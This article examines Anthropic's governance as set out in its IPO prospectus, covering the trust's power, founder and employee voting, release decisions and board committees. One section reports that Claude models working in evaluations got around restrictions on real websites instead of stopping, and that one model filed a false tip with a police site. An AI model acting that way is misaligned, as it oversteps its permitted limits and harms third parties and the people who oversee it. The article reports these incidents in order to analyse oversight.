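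Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E shares, which Popular AI says carry votes on specified protections. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, so the old worry about large investors now seems less pressing than the founders and employees acting together.

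Requiring the employees' agreement restrains the founders, because many people join Anthropic for its mission and might refuse to weaken the trust for profit. But in a dispute over Amodei's job, employees might well side with him, partly because they own shares and could lose money in a crisis. They might then be able to vote with the founders to curb the body that had removed him, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get Sam Altman back.

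How much this weakens the trust depends on how quickly the founders and employees can make a change. If it takes them months, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei and install a successor first. If they can do it within days, the trustees might hesitate to begin removing him.

Outsiders have little power to defend the trust. Under the 2023 agreement, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. At OpenAI, state attorneys general can also enforce the safety commitments.

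### Who decides on a dangerous model

Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model, according to Stokel-Walker. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no "explicit mandate" that management defer to the board.

The board can still stop a release, but management seems to have no duty to ask the directors first. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's internal rules for severe risks, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to proceed and then informed the board and the trust.

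In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust fills both of their seats, so the committee is independent of the founders. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which is relevant experience for judging whether a product is safe enough to sell. But neither he nor Liddell made his career in AI research, so they probably rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to explain what a model might do. OpenAI's safety committee includes two AI researchers.

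The nominations and governance committee is less independent because it includes Daniela Amodei. Anthropic can put her there because the trust controls most board seats, which qualifies the company for the same Nasdaq exemptions as SpaceX. Her seat lets her influence how the board is run, but not choose the directors the trust appoints.

### The unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

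In one case in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

That delay matters because directors cannot respond to an incident the company has not noticed. There seems to be no public account of when the directors or trustees learned about any of these actions, or whether the board or management ordered the suspension. The suspension was a serious response, since it presumably made some tests less realistic, but it could reflect either firm oversight by the board or a sensible decision by managers that the directors only heard about later.

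On the day Anthropic published its findings, two of the trust's five trustee seats and one of its four board seats were also empty. The trustees added Stubbs less than two weeks later. Nothing suggests that the vacancies caused the incidents or slowed the response, but they left fewer independent people to question management.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has also agreed to embed outside evaluators in the company. They could give directors information that management has not selected, if they can speak to the safety committee directly.

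### Independence and an untested power

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence, and he called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders were an obvious choice to make the first selection. Trustees choose later trustees, although people often pick successors who think as they do.

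Cuéllar's move raises a more specific concern. A trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even without owning any shares. Nothing published suggests that this influenced Cuéllar. Anthropic could address this by barring trustees from working for it for a few years after they leave the trust.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's design for the trust calls for expertise in AI safety, but none of the present trustees is mainly known for research in it, which supports his view. However, a decision to dismiss a chief executive usually depends on honesty and judgement, which experienced outsiders can assess. They would need technical advice to decide whether a containment failure was avoidable.

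Other critics object that public investors have little say. Anthropic intended to insulate itself from investor pressure, and it told buyers so before they bought. It calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). That may be true, but the judgement comes from the founders' own company, and the trust exists partly in case it is wrong.

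The trustees have appointed directors, but they do not appear to have removed one against management's wishes. Their power can have an effect even if they don't use it, because managers may drop a plan they expect the trust's directors to reject. Outsiders would rarely see that happen, and they cannot tell whether managers are holding back or the trustees simply agree with the founders.

When the founders leave and their share lapses, Class A shareholders will elect the three directors the trust does not appoint, and the board will move to staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Staggered terms would make it harder for investors to replace their three directors quickly, and the trust would still appoint the other four if they did.
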